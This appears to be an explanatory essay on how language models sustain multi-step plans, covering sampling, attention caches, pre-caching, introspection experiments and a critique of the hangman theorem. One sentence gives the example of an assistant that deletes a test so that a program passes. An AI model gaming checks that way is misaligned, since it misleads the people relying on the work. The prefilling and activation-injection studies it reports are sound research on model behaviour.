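# How language models keep to multi-step plans when every token is computed from the text so far

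## How a language model writes, and what keeping a plan requires

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from the text so far, how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots, coding assistants and story-writing programs all work by repeating this computation, adding a little text each time. The procedure doesn't require a goal or an outline, yet the output often looks planned. Stories set up their endings, and assistants work through tasks of many steps.

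### The generation loop

Models work with tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words but 27 tokens. The context is all the text available to the model when it computes the next token, including what the model has already written. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the context and produces a probability for every possible next token.

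In the textbook's example, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut down to four candidates. The forward pass gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one of them at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It might generate a random number between 0 and 1 and pick "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the context and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". The new probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The program samples again and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

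In symbols, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write it, the model is a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ are the tokens of the context and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Each draw changes the context for the next, so the possible continuations form a tree, and sampling follows one path through it. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In the example, the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. If the first draw had been "the", which happens about one time in three, the second forward pass would have started from different text.

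### Temperature

The network's raw output is a score for each token, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature enters at this point. The program divides every score by a number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. At τ = 1 the division changes nothing. Below 1 it widens the gaps between scores, so the likeliest tokens gain at the expense of the rest. Above 1 it narrows them.

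In an invented example, a story has reached the words "Mara waited until the guard slept, then crept towards the". At temperature 1, the probabilities of the candidate next words "window", "door" and "cellar" are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers, giving 256 to 16 to 1, while a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, giving 4 to 2 to 1.

| Next token | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
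|---|---|---|---|
| window | 93.8% | 76.2% | 57.1% |
| door | 5.9% | 19.0% | 28.6% |
| cellar | 0.4% | 4.8% | 14.3% |

Raising the temperature makes the unlikely candidate turn up more often, but the order of the candidates stays the same. Mara heads for the cellar once in 273 draws at the lowest of these settings and once in 7 at the highest. Jurafsky and Martin use more extreme temperatures in their own example. At 0.1, the leading candidate's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.95, and at 100 all four candidates have a probability of 0.25, so the scores hardly affect the choice.

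Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, which is the limit of the formula as τ approaches 0. Truncation rules discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe two such rules: top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p.

### The model and the character

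Mara plans to get out of the house, in whatever sense a character in a story can plan, but it is much less clear that the network has this plan. The now common way of separating the two comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a wrong answer shows a gap in the student's knowledge, not in the laws. Similarly, the knowledge and goals shown in a generated text belong to the character that the text has set up. Given a different opening, the same weights (the numbers that training fixes in the network) will produce a character with the opposite goals.

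This complicates the question of whether a model keeps to plans. Characters are short-lived and may vanish when the scene changes. Several can share a scene and want incompatible things, so the same network has to supply words for both Mara and the guard whose job is to stop her. Training on prediction also doesn't favour a character's success. Janus points out that the ambitious villain undone by one careless oversight is a predictable pattern in stories, and a model that predicts stories well will sometimes write it. If the guard catches Mara at the window, her plan has failed, but the model may still be working as its training shaped it to.

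Janus was describing models trained only to predict text. Developers now add further training stages. Jurafsky and Martin list instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions together with correct responses, and preference alignment, which trains it towards the kind of response that people rated better. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the first stage of training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and that the later stages select and refine one of them, "the Assistant", whose lines the model then writes in conversations with users. On their account, the later stages mostly do not turn the model itself into the agent.

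Marks and colleagues offer some behavioural evidence. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This is weak evidence on its own, since such phrases are common in popular science. The interpretability results they survey are stronger evidence. Researchers have found patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass, that are strong when people in the training text are being sycophantic or secretive. When researchers inject those patterns while the model writes the Assistant's part, the Assistant behaves that way too. This suggests that the model builds the Assistant from the same patterns as its other characters. It does not settle whether the network also has some agency of its own behind the character, which Marks and colleagues leave open.

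For most purposes, then, an assistant that sets out to repair a program is like Mara, because its plan is a character's plan. We need to explain how a model that computes one token at a time can keep that character following the plan.

### What keeping a plan demands

A plan is a goal and a set of steps chosen because they lead to it. Mara's goal is to leave the house unseen. Her steps are to pocket a spoon at supper, wait for the guard to fall asleep, and use the spoon to work the window latch loose. The text can keep to this plan only if three conditions hold.

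To keep to a plan, a model has to keep the same goal, but it can change the steps. Several pages on, Mara must still be trying to leave, unless something in the story gives her a reason to stop. If she finds bars on the window, she can try the roof instead. It is more troubling when each step looks sensible but the goal changes. For example, an assistant might set out to fix a program so that it passes a test and end up deleting the test.

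Keeping a plan also requires the model to write present steps for the sake of later ones. This is hard to establish from the finished story, which would read the same whether or not it was true. The model may have put the spoon in the supper scene because Mara will need it at the window, or it may have put it there because suppers have spoons, then found a use for it two paragraphs later.

Benzon (2023), in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word*, observed that ChatGPT's stories kept following the same sequence: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. This looked to Benzon like a loose overall plan, already in place at the first words. A commenter replied that ChatGPT would presumably finish a story in the same shape even if somebody else had written the first half, in which case the shape would reflect only what stories are like.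 Both readings fit the stories, so we can't tell which is right from the overall shape of a text.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) offers a stricter test, for planning that takes place in the activations without appearing in the text. It requires the model to have an internal representation that causes a particular word or concept to appear later, and that also shapes the words before it so that it fits. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. If an internal representation of "accountant" causes the "an", the model has chosen the article to fit a noun it hasn't written yet.

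The last condition is that the plan resumes after a disturbance. The guard may wake up, a user may interrupt with an unrelated question, or a command that an assistant runs may return an error. Such a detour does no harm if the output later returns to the plan, but it is a derailment if the output never does. Counting wrong steps is therefore a poor way to measure whether plans survive, because one wrong step may end the plan while twenty others are corrected.

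### The worry

There are two reasons to doubt that generated text can meet these conditions. There may be nowhere to keep an intention, and chance may disrupt it.

A person can keep a plan in mind for hours without mentioning it to anyone, but a character in generated text has no comparable place to keep one. The model's weights stay fixed while it writes. They may hold a good deal about prisoners and escapes in general, but nothing about this Mara on this night. The activations reflect her situation, but the model computes them from the weights and the context, even where a cache stores some of them for reuse. So Mara's intention doesn't exist apart from the text, the weights and what the model computes from the two, and the model has to derive it again at each step.

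Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, said in a talk that as ChatGPT writes each word, "it doesn't have a global plan about what's going to happen". Benzon quotes this in order to dispute it, and a commenter on Benzon's post explained the reasoning behind Wolfram's claim. At "Once upon a time,", the model must rebuild from scratch whatever plan it had at "Once upon a", and the result could change dramatically one token later, even if the model had predicted that token. A jazz soloist, by contrast, has thoughts that are not in the notes played so far. The commenter also cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plays a given position equally well whether it reached that position itself or somebody set up the board that way, so any plan it had was on the board.

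A model could derive an intention again by inferring it from the text. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that when predicting the next word, models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, though only approximately and in part. A reader who opens a novel in the middle is in a similar position, trying to tell from the page what each person wants, and how well that goes depends on how much the page reveals.

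The text so far can leave a choice open, as Shanahan and colleagues illustrate with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would settle on an object, such as a lamp, and answer accordingly. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, but has no particular object behind them. If the user gives up and asks for the solution, the chatbot names something that fits. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This is an illustration, not a measured result, but it follows directly from the loop, because two draws can differ when several objects fit the answers. Likewise, the text does not settle a purpose that Mara has never voiced or acted on.

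The second reason is that each token is drawn at random. Even a model that inferred Mara's intention perfectly at every step would only turn it into probabilities, and a random number would then select the token. Jurafsky and Martin explain that in sampling with no adjustment, each of the odd tokens at the bottom of the distribution is very improbable, but there are so many that together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. The University of Washington slides caricature the result as "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel."

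Nonsense of that sort is easy to spot, but a sampled token can also be fluent and still conflict with the plan. In the story about Mara, "door" is a reasonable word with a probability of 19% at temperature 1, so no rule for removing absurd tokens would exclude it. If the guard is asleep across the doorway, though, that word may end the escape.

The loop has no step that removes a token. Once "door" or "cellar" is in the context, every later forward pass depends on it. The first stage of training does little to prepare a model for this because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, it always supplies the correct preceding text, written by people, and never the model's own guesses. When the model generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

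Each half of the worry makes the other worse. A person who takes a wrong turn can compare it with the plan they remember. But if an unlucky draw sends Mara toward the cellar, the next forward pass computes its probabilities for a story in which she is going there, and nothing records that she needed to reach the window unless the earlier text makes that clear.

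## What is carried from one token to the next, and what is lost

Mara's intention to leave the house can come from the text, which states or implies it; from the weights, which favour the usual ways of continuing a story about a prisoner; or from the activations, which the network computes from the text and the weights. So it isn't obvious whether the activations can keep anything of their own. That depends on how one forward pass uses the results of earlier ones.

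### Attention and the cache

The network has a separate set of activations for each token in the context. A token's place in the sequence is called its position. The activations at each position start as a list of numbers that represents the token, then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a second operation processes the result at each position separately.

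Attention is a kind of weighted lookup. At each position, the layer multiplies the activations by three matrices from the weights, which gives three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the position is looking for, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is the information that other positions receive from it. To update position i, the layer compares the query there with the key at every position from 1 to i. Each comparison gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The layer then adds up the values in those proportions. In the notation of Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, the calculation is:

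yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, aᵢⱼ is position j's share of the update of position i, and both sums run over positions 1 to i.

Suppose the story has reached "crept towards the", and only three earlier words matter. Their scores are 2 for "window", 1 for "guard" and 0 for "supper". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Most of the information in the update therefore comes from "window". A real layer does this for every position in the context and runs many such lookups in parallel with different matrices.

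By the middle layers, the activations at "window" have drawn on the earlier part of the sentence, so they may represent the window as the exit Mara means to use. Later positions can use this interpretation instead of computing it again. Information can move up through the layers and on to later positions, but not back to earlier positions. A result from a high layer can reach a lower layer at a later position only through the token that the model writes.

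Because no position reads from later ones, a new word at the end of the story can't change the keys and values of the words before it. Programs therefore store these keys and values in a cache. After the model writes "the", the next forward pass computes a query, a key and a value for only that token at each layer. It compares the query with the stored keys, mixes the stored values, and adds the new key and value to the cache. Without the cache, the program would have to run the whole story through the network again for every new token.

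### Reading the cache or recomputing it

Reusing the cache and recomputing from the full text should give the same probabilities. The activations entering the first layer at position j depend only on token j and its place in the text. Each layer combines activations from positions 1 to j, so at every layer the activations at position j depend only on the first j tokens and the weights. The only random step is sampling the next token, which happens after the forward pass. If the program discards the cache and processes the same text again, it gets the same keys and values.

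*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tests part of this argument by rebuilding the cached keys and values from each position's running activations. The error was exactly zero for every model tested in which each position can attend to all earlier ones. The models were small, with those listed having between 135 million and 1.5 billion weights, but the result follows from the structure of the calculation and shouldn't depend on size.

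In practice, rounding does introduce small differences. Computers often run these models with 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits, so the order of additions matters. In this format 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice to 2048 leaves it unchanged, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2050. Programs that use a cache add numbers in a different order from programs that don't. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that the two consistently produce different numerical outputs and can write different tokens. A tiny difference is enough if two tokens are almost tied, and once one token differs, the text after it can differ too. The paper describes this divergence as systematic rather than as noise. But the divergence comes from the order of additions, so it gives the model no record of what Mara wants.

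This answers part of the worry that a model must rebuild its plan from scratch at every token. If the text and the weights determine that Mara is trying to reach the window, the network will compute the same result whether it reads the cache or repeats the whole calculation. The next forward pass includes one more token, which may change the result. Text such as "Mara stopped, and decided to stay" should change it, but "Mara took another step" leaves the evidence for her intention nearly the same. Rebuilding a plan is therefore likely to alter it only if the evidence has changed, or if the text and the weights never determined the plan in the first place.

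### Aims in the weights and aims in the text

An editor can remove Mara's aims just by changing the sentence in which she decides to leave. Early chatbots had a similar weakness. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a short description at the start of the context set up the chatbot's character, and the conversation then extended or overwrote that description. A user could steer the character into a quite different role, sometimes without meaning to.

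Like a story character's aims, an assistant's current task depends on the text, since nothing in the weights refers to the particular program a user wants repaired. But further training also gives assistants general tendencies, such as being helpful or preferring one kind of answer. Because these tendencies are in the weights, which are used in every forward pass, they should survive some changes to the text that would erase a story character's aims.

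Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences. They used 1,527 two-option questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each in seven wordings and kept only those the model answered the same way every time. They then inserted text into the assistant's own turn, a technique known as prefilling, so that the assistant appeared to be arguing for the option it normally rejects. When they inserted written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time.

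As a control, Wang and colleagues inserted text that argued for the model's usual answer. In all eight models, the odds of moving away from the inserted text were between 6.5 and 32.4 times higher when it opposed the usual answer. So the models were returning to preferences that nobody had written into the context, rather than rejecting any foreign text. They didn't need to recognise the tampering to do this. Detecting inserted text was only very weakly correlated with resisting it (0.08), and when the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without reporting any tampering in 25% of cases. Still, it went along with the inserted reasoning slightly more often than not, which shows that a few sentences of contrary text can outweigh a model's trained aims.

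Training can also settle choices that look arbitrary. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave models eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. In every case, the answers concentrated on fewer topics after assistant training than before it. If the weights favour one food strongly enough, the assistant will come back to it each time without having written it down.

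G. and Lindsey also measured how spread out the next-token probabilities were. When the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B read ordinary web text, the median spread was about that of a choice among six equally likely tokens. When it read its own replies, the median spread was close to zero. When they instructed the model to play other characters, its uncertainty was lower if the same character had written the text and was now continuing it, and lowest if that character was the default assistant. This is evidence that training sets the assistant apart from other characters, although the model can keep any of them fairly consistent.

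### Whether models prepare information for later tokens

The cache makes earlier activations available, but the network may not compute any of them for the sake of later tokens. Perhaps each forward pass computes only what it needs for the next token, and the results happen to be useful in later passes. Wu and colleagues call this explanation "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the network does extra computation, useless for the next token, because the result will probably help with later ones.

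Pre-caching can arise even though each prediction concerns only one token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error, and the error at position j depends on activations at earlier positions, which position j reads through attention. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, the total adjustment is:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction made at position i, while those with j > i adjust the computation there to improve later predictions, which teaches the network to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms and called this myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier activations, but training never rewards it for making them useful for later predictions. If it does worse than an ordinary model, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

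They first built an artificial task in which preparing ahead should help. The model receives a series of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better by computing one at each position and storing it for later. The ordinary models did this. A probe could read the sine of the current number from the activations after the first layer, and the sines of the earlier numbers only after the second. In the version where the sum came up 1% of the time, the ordinary model had an error of 0.096 and the myopic model 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model computed each sine even though there was about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) that it would never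 be needed.

Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on passages of 64 tokens. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that couldn't read earlier positions. Myopic training therefore preserved about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but did worse than the ordinary model as the text grew longer. So for small models, breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier activations contribute.

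The share of pre-caching grew with model size when the comparison was repeated on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. These models are small by current standards, and 64 tokens are only a few sentences, so the experiments don't show how much preparation a current assistant does over several pages. They do show that training on next-token prediction can produce preparation when the task rewards it.

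Both explanations can be true of Mara's plan. Knowing that she wants to reach the window helps the model predict the next word, and the same information remains useful in the next paragraph, so her intention can persist as a breadcrumb. A detail that doesn't matter until ten words later is harder to explain this way.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether later forward passes use what earlier ones computed about the coming answer. A Claude model reads a sentence and must say what word comes to mind. The experimenter inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its answer, and in the next message asks whether it meant to say that. The model typically replies that the word was an accident.

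The model could reach that verdict in two ways. It could work out again from the sentence what it would have said, or it could compare "bread" with activations from before the answer, which already reflected what the assistant was going to say. To tell these apart, Lindsey isolated a pattern of activations that represented an intention to talk about bread, by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then reran the conversation with this pattern added to the activations at the original sentence. The text was unchanged, but the model now tended to accept "bread" as what it had meant to say, and it made up a reason the word had come to mind.

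Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words under three conditions: no injection, the pattern for the inserted word, and the pattern for some other word. Injecting the matching pattern made the model less likely to call the inserted word an accident, and the effect was larger than with an unrelated pattern. The reduction was clear only for injections in a certain range of layers, peaking slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting the pattern after the inserted word, at the question about whether it was an accident, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the original sentence, so the injection had not simply garbled its reading of the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed weaker ones.

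The network most likely compares an answer with its own earlier predictions, which remain in the cache. Lindsey suggests that attention could make this comparison directly, if the query represents the word that appeared and the key represents the word that the earlier activations had predicted. For an assistant, a prediction of its own next word is close to an intention, because the program draws the next word from that prediction.

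G. and Lindsey obtained a similar result in Llama 3.1 without adding an artificial pattern. They asked the model to think of a food, made its answer begin "Haggis is", and had it report whether someone had supplied that opening. Across five such topics, the probability that it reported an inserted opening was between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the cached keys and values of the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap worked in all eight topics tried. When the model had chosen a topic freely, cached entries from a question about something else could make it falsely report an insertion.

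These swaps worked even when G. and Lindsey made them after the answer was complete, so the model must have used the earlier positions when it made its judgment. It is less clear what information it got from them. The replacement entries came from a question that names haggis, so they may have changed how the model represented the question rather than a separate intention to answer in a certain way. Lindsey's injection is better evidence on this point because the sentence remained readable throughout.

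It is less clear how reliably models can use such information. In a separate test, Lindsey injected a concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials at the best settings, although the standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it was building the cache for the first exchange, and removed the injection before asking about it. When the prompt gave no explanation, the injection raised the probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how a cache could carry such information, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. On Llama 3.3, a similar explanation made detection less accurate, so the effect depends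 heavily on the model and the prompt.

Other researchers dispute how to interpret this ability. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models can notice that something is wrong without being able to say what, and then guess common words such as "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models detect injections, but ask whether the models represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity. These objections apply less to the experiment with inserted words, because the pattern for "bread" worked better than the pattern for an unrelated word. For a plan, whether this counts as introspection matters less than the fact that earlier activations contain specific information about what was coming and later forward passes use it.

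The cache is still not an independent memory, because in normal use any intention it holds follows from the text and the weights. An injected concept is in the cache only because an experimenter put it there. If the program discarded the cache and processed the same text again without the injection, the model would again call "bread" an accident.

### Choices that were never written down

The model loses any choice that the text and weights leave open unless that choice is written down. Suppose the model is answering the questions in a game of twenty questions, and a lamp and a kettle are equally likely to be the object given the answers so far. The network computes a probability of 50% for each, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. Randomness enters only when a token is selected, and no token so far has named an object, so the model has not settled on either one.

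*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise and compares the chatbot's version to one described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In Wheeler's version, the players don't agree on an object beforehand, and each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones.

Someone who watches a single complete game can't distinguish an ideal player of Wheeler's version from an ordinary player. For example, if two of four equally likely objects are electric, a player who picks an object at the start will answer "yes" to "Is it electric?" in half of all games. A player who hasn't picked one can answer "yes" with a probability of one half and, after a "yes", consider only the electric objects. If both continue in this way, any given sequence of questions and answers is as likely with one player as with the other. The difference appears only when somebody returns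 to the same point in the game and asks again. Similarly, a reader who sees one version of Mara's story can't tell whether she had settled on the window all along.

Actual models are less careful than this ideal player, and they can contradict themselves because they never made the choice. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, using the game in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. They also tried to prove that a chatbot that sees only the public conversation cannot play properly.

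### The hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues define a public-only chat agent as one whose reply depends on nothing but the conversation so far and the user's latest message:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The agent's task is to privately choose a secret s from a set of possible secrets and then answer every message by a fixed rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where Hₜ₋₁ is the earlier conversation and xₜ is the new message. The reply is yₜ, and the agent's policy π gives a probability for each possible reply. In hangman, s is the word, and the rule determines whether a guessed letter is in it and where.

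They then set two conditions. Hidden-state consistency requires some fixed secret for which all the replies follow the rule. Public underdetermination requires that at least one other secret still fits the conversation until the rules of the game settle the answer. According to their theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

The proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose the board shows "c a _", so that "cat" and "car" both fit, and the user guesses the letter t. The agent has to reveal the t if the secret is "cat" and say there is no t if it is "car". But the agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so its reply has the same probabilities in both, and it can't be certain of replying correctly in each.

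As stated, though, the theorem has a counterexample: an agent whose weights make it choose "cat" as the secret word in every game. Its replies depend only on the conversation, since the word is part of its policy. They all follow the rule for "cat", so the agent meets the consistency condition. It also meets the underdetermination condition, because other words such as "car" fit what the user has seen until the guesses rule them out. The proof fails because it compares a case in which the secret is "cat" with one in which it is "car", and the second case never occurs for this agent. The proof shows that a public-only agent can't be consistent with every possible secret, but the definition requires consistency with only one.

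The theorem needs a further assumption, which is that the agent makes its choice at random and in private. If "cat" and "car" are equally likely and nothing in the conversation reflects which one came up, then an agent with no record of the choice can match it with a probability of at most one half:

½ π(reveal t) + ½ π(reject t) ≤ ½

The conclusion holds under this assumption, and it also explains the problem with twenty questions. The model can access a secret fixed by its weights on every turn, but it loses a randomly chosen one unless something records it.

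An assistant could even vary the word from game to game without a private record. Sampling might lead it to open one game with "Sure, I have a word" and another with "Okay, ready when you are", and that difference stays in the text. In principle, the weights could contain a rule that turns each opening into a different secret word, which the network could then derive again on every turn. The experiments give no sign that current models do this.

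### The forked games

Baldelli and colleagues tested models by playing four turns of each game and then splitting the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the game so far, including the revealed word. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the other four. It also failed if it had given the word away earlier in the game.

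In a second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness while a medical student asks about symptoms. Each model played each task 50 times at a temperature of 0.3. The models were reasoning models, which produce written reasoning before they reply, and in the basic condition the program deleted this reasoning after each turn. In that condition, a model may actually have picked a word by sampling it in its reasoning before the program erased it.

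The table gives the percentage of games the models passed. "Private notes" refers to the best-performing kind, a short text that the model rewrote after each turn and the program put back into the context for the next turn.

| Task and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, all reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
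| Hangman, private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, all reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Diagnosis, private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

The low scores without a private record show that these models did not settle on a word in any stable way. The theorem doesn't make low scores inevitable, since the agent that always plays "cat" would pass every game. Even if the weights made some words likelier than others, the models rarely named a word in one branch and gave matching answers in the others. Four commercial and research systems that search past conversations for relevant facts did no better at hangman, scoring at most 14%. They could only retrieve what was in the conversation, and the word had never been there. One of them did reach 50% on the diagnosis task with GPT-OSS 120B.

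The models also failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the word it had revealed in the other branch. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words at once in hangman. When Qwen3 32B played a patient, it tended to name the illness outright, which explains why notes hardly helped it on that task.

The remedy that worked was to write the secret down in notes that the user couldn't see but that were part of the model's context like any other text. These notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about a tenth of what it took to keep all the reasoning. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested the same solution in 2023, either as a hidden monologue that names the object or as a coded message in the visible conversation. Agents that work on long tasks rely on notes in a similar way.

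Few plans depend on secrets of this kind. Mara's wish to escape is clear from the story, so the network can infer it again. But if the window and the roof are equally good exits, and she has chosen the roof without saying or doing anything about it, that choice doesn't exist for the model. This is harmless if the choice can be made later, but not if an earlier step depended on it, for example if she needed to steal a rope at supper and took a spoon instead.

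### Coherence made after the fact

A story can often hide such a gap, because every forward pass takes in the details already in the text. If Mara still has a spoon from supper, the model is more likely to have her use it later, since stories tend to use the objects they draw attention to. Whether she works the latch loose with it, digs through a wall, or throws it to distract the guard, the supper scene will look like preparation, and readers will naturally credit the model with foresight it may not have had.

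In text adventures written by language models, the program often starts with a hidden world and plot, and the player then wanders away from them. The essay *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning* proposes deliberately discarding the hidden plot at regular intervals. The model would keep everything the player has seen, come up with several explanations of it, and continue each one far enough to judge how good a story it makes. It would then reduce the best one to a short description of the world, discard the rest, and carry on. A chance event from the first hour could become a clue to the ending, because the model would have written the ending around it. The essay reports no test of this idea.

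The essay also sets a limit on this method. The murderer in a detective story can't keep changing once the player has examined the evidence, even if each new solution fits the clues. The essay therefore recommends making a hidden fact harder to change as its visible consequences accumulate. Plans have the same limit, since a model can decide later what a spoon was for but can't go back and put a rope in Mara's cell.

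One test for foresight is to keep the supper scene and generate the rest of the story many times. If Mara uses the spoon on the latch in one version and digs with it in another, the model introduced the spoon before its use was determined. If she uses it on the latch every time, the text and the weights had already determined that use by the end of supper. Even then, the latch may just be the most obvious use for a spoon that the model included without planning that use. To rule that out, researchers would have to change a representation of the later use before the model writes "spoon", as they have done with the rhymes at the ends of lines of verse.

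## Why choosing one token at a time need not lose a plan

Every word of Mara's story comes from a random draw, whether or not the model has computed in advance what the spoon is for. Each draw settles only one word, but the probabilities behind it can already reflect the words that may follow. If those probabilities are exact, drawing one token at a time produces any given story with the same probability as drawing a complete story at once.

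### The chain rule

Suppose that in 60% of a collection of stories, Mara pockets a spoon and leaves by the window, and in the other 40%, she pockets a rope and leaves by the roof. We could produce a story by picking a complete one at random. We could also draw the object first, with a 60% chance of the spoon and a 40% chance of the rope, and then draw the exit given the object. Every story with the spoon continues to the window, so after "spoon", "window" has a probability of 100%. Drawing in two steps therefore produces the same two stories in the same proportions, and never combines the spoon with the roof.

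The story keeps to its plan because each draw depends on the ones before it. If the model instead drew the exit independently of the object, using the overall frequencies of 60% window and 40% roof, the two would mismatch in 48% of stories (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6).

The general principle is the chain rule of probability. For a text of T tokens:

p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

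Each factor on the right is the probability that a text begins with the first t tokens divided by the probability that it begins with the first t − 1. When we multiply these ratios, the top of each cancels the bottom of the next, leaving only the probability of the complete text. So sampling from the exact next-token probabilities, at temperature 1 and with no truncation rule, produces every complete text with exactly that text's probability (Karan and Du, 2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*). This also covers texts of different lengths, because the token that marks the end has a probability at each step like any other.

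The rule applies to any collection of texts, however strongly their endings depend on their beginnings. It also doesn't require the model to settle on the window before it writes "spoon". This is why an ideal player of twenty questions who never picks an object can give answers indistinguishable from those of a player who does.

### Scores that include the future

The example leaves open how a next-token probability can reflect what comes later. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, answer this by starting from scores for complete texts. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score R, and the probability of the text is proportional to exp(R). Such a model can favour texts that are good as a whole, but sampling from it is hard because there are so many texts to compare. Blondel and colleagues write R as a sum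 of contributions from the individual tokens and work out which next-token scores would produce the same texts with the same probabilities. The answer is:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s ⊕ y)

V(s) = log Σ_y exp q(s, y)

Here s is the context, y is a candidate for the next token, and s ⊕ y is the context with that token added. The immediate reward r(s, y) is the token's own contribution to the score of the text. The value V measures how good the possible continuations of a context are. The network has to output the token's total score, q(s, y), before softmax. For the token that ends the text, q equals r, because nothing follows. The probability of a token is exp(q(s, y) − V(s)), which is softmax in another form.

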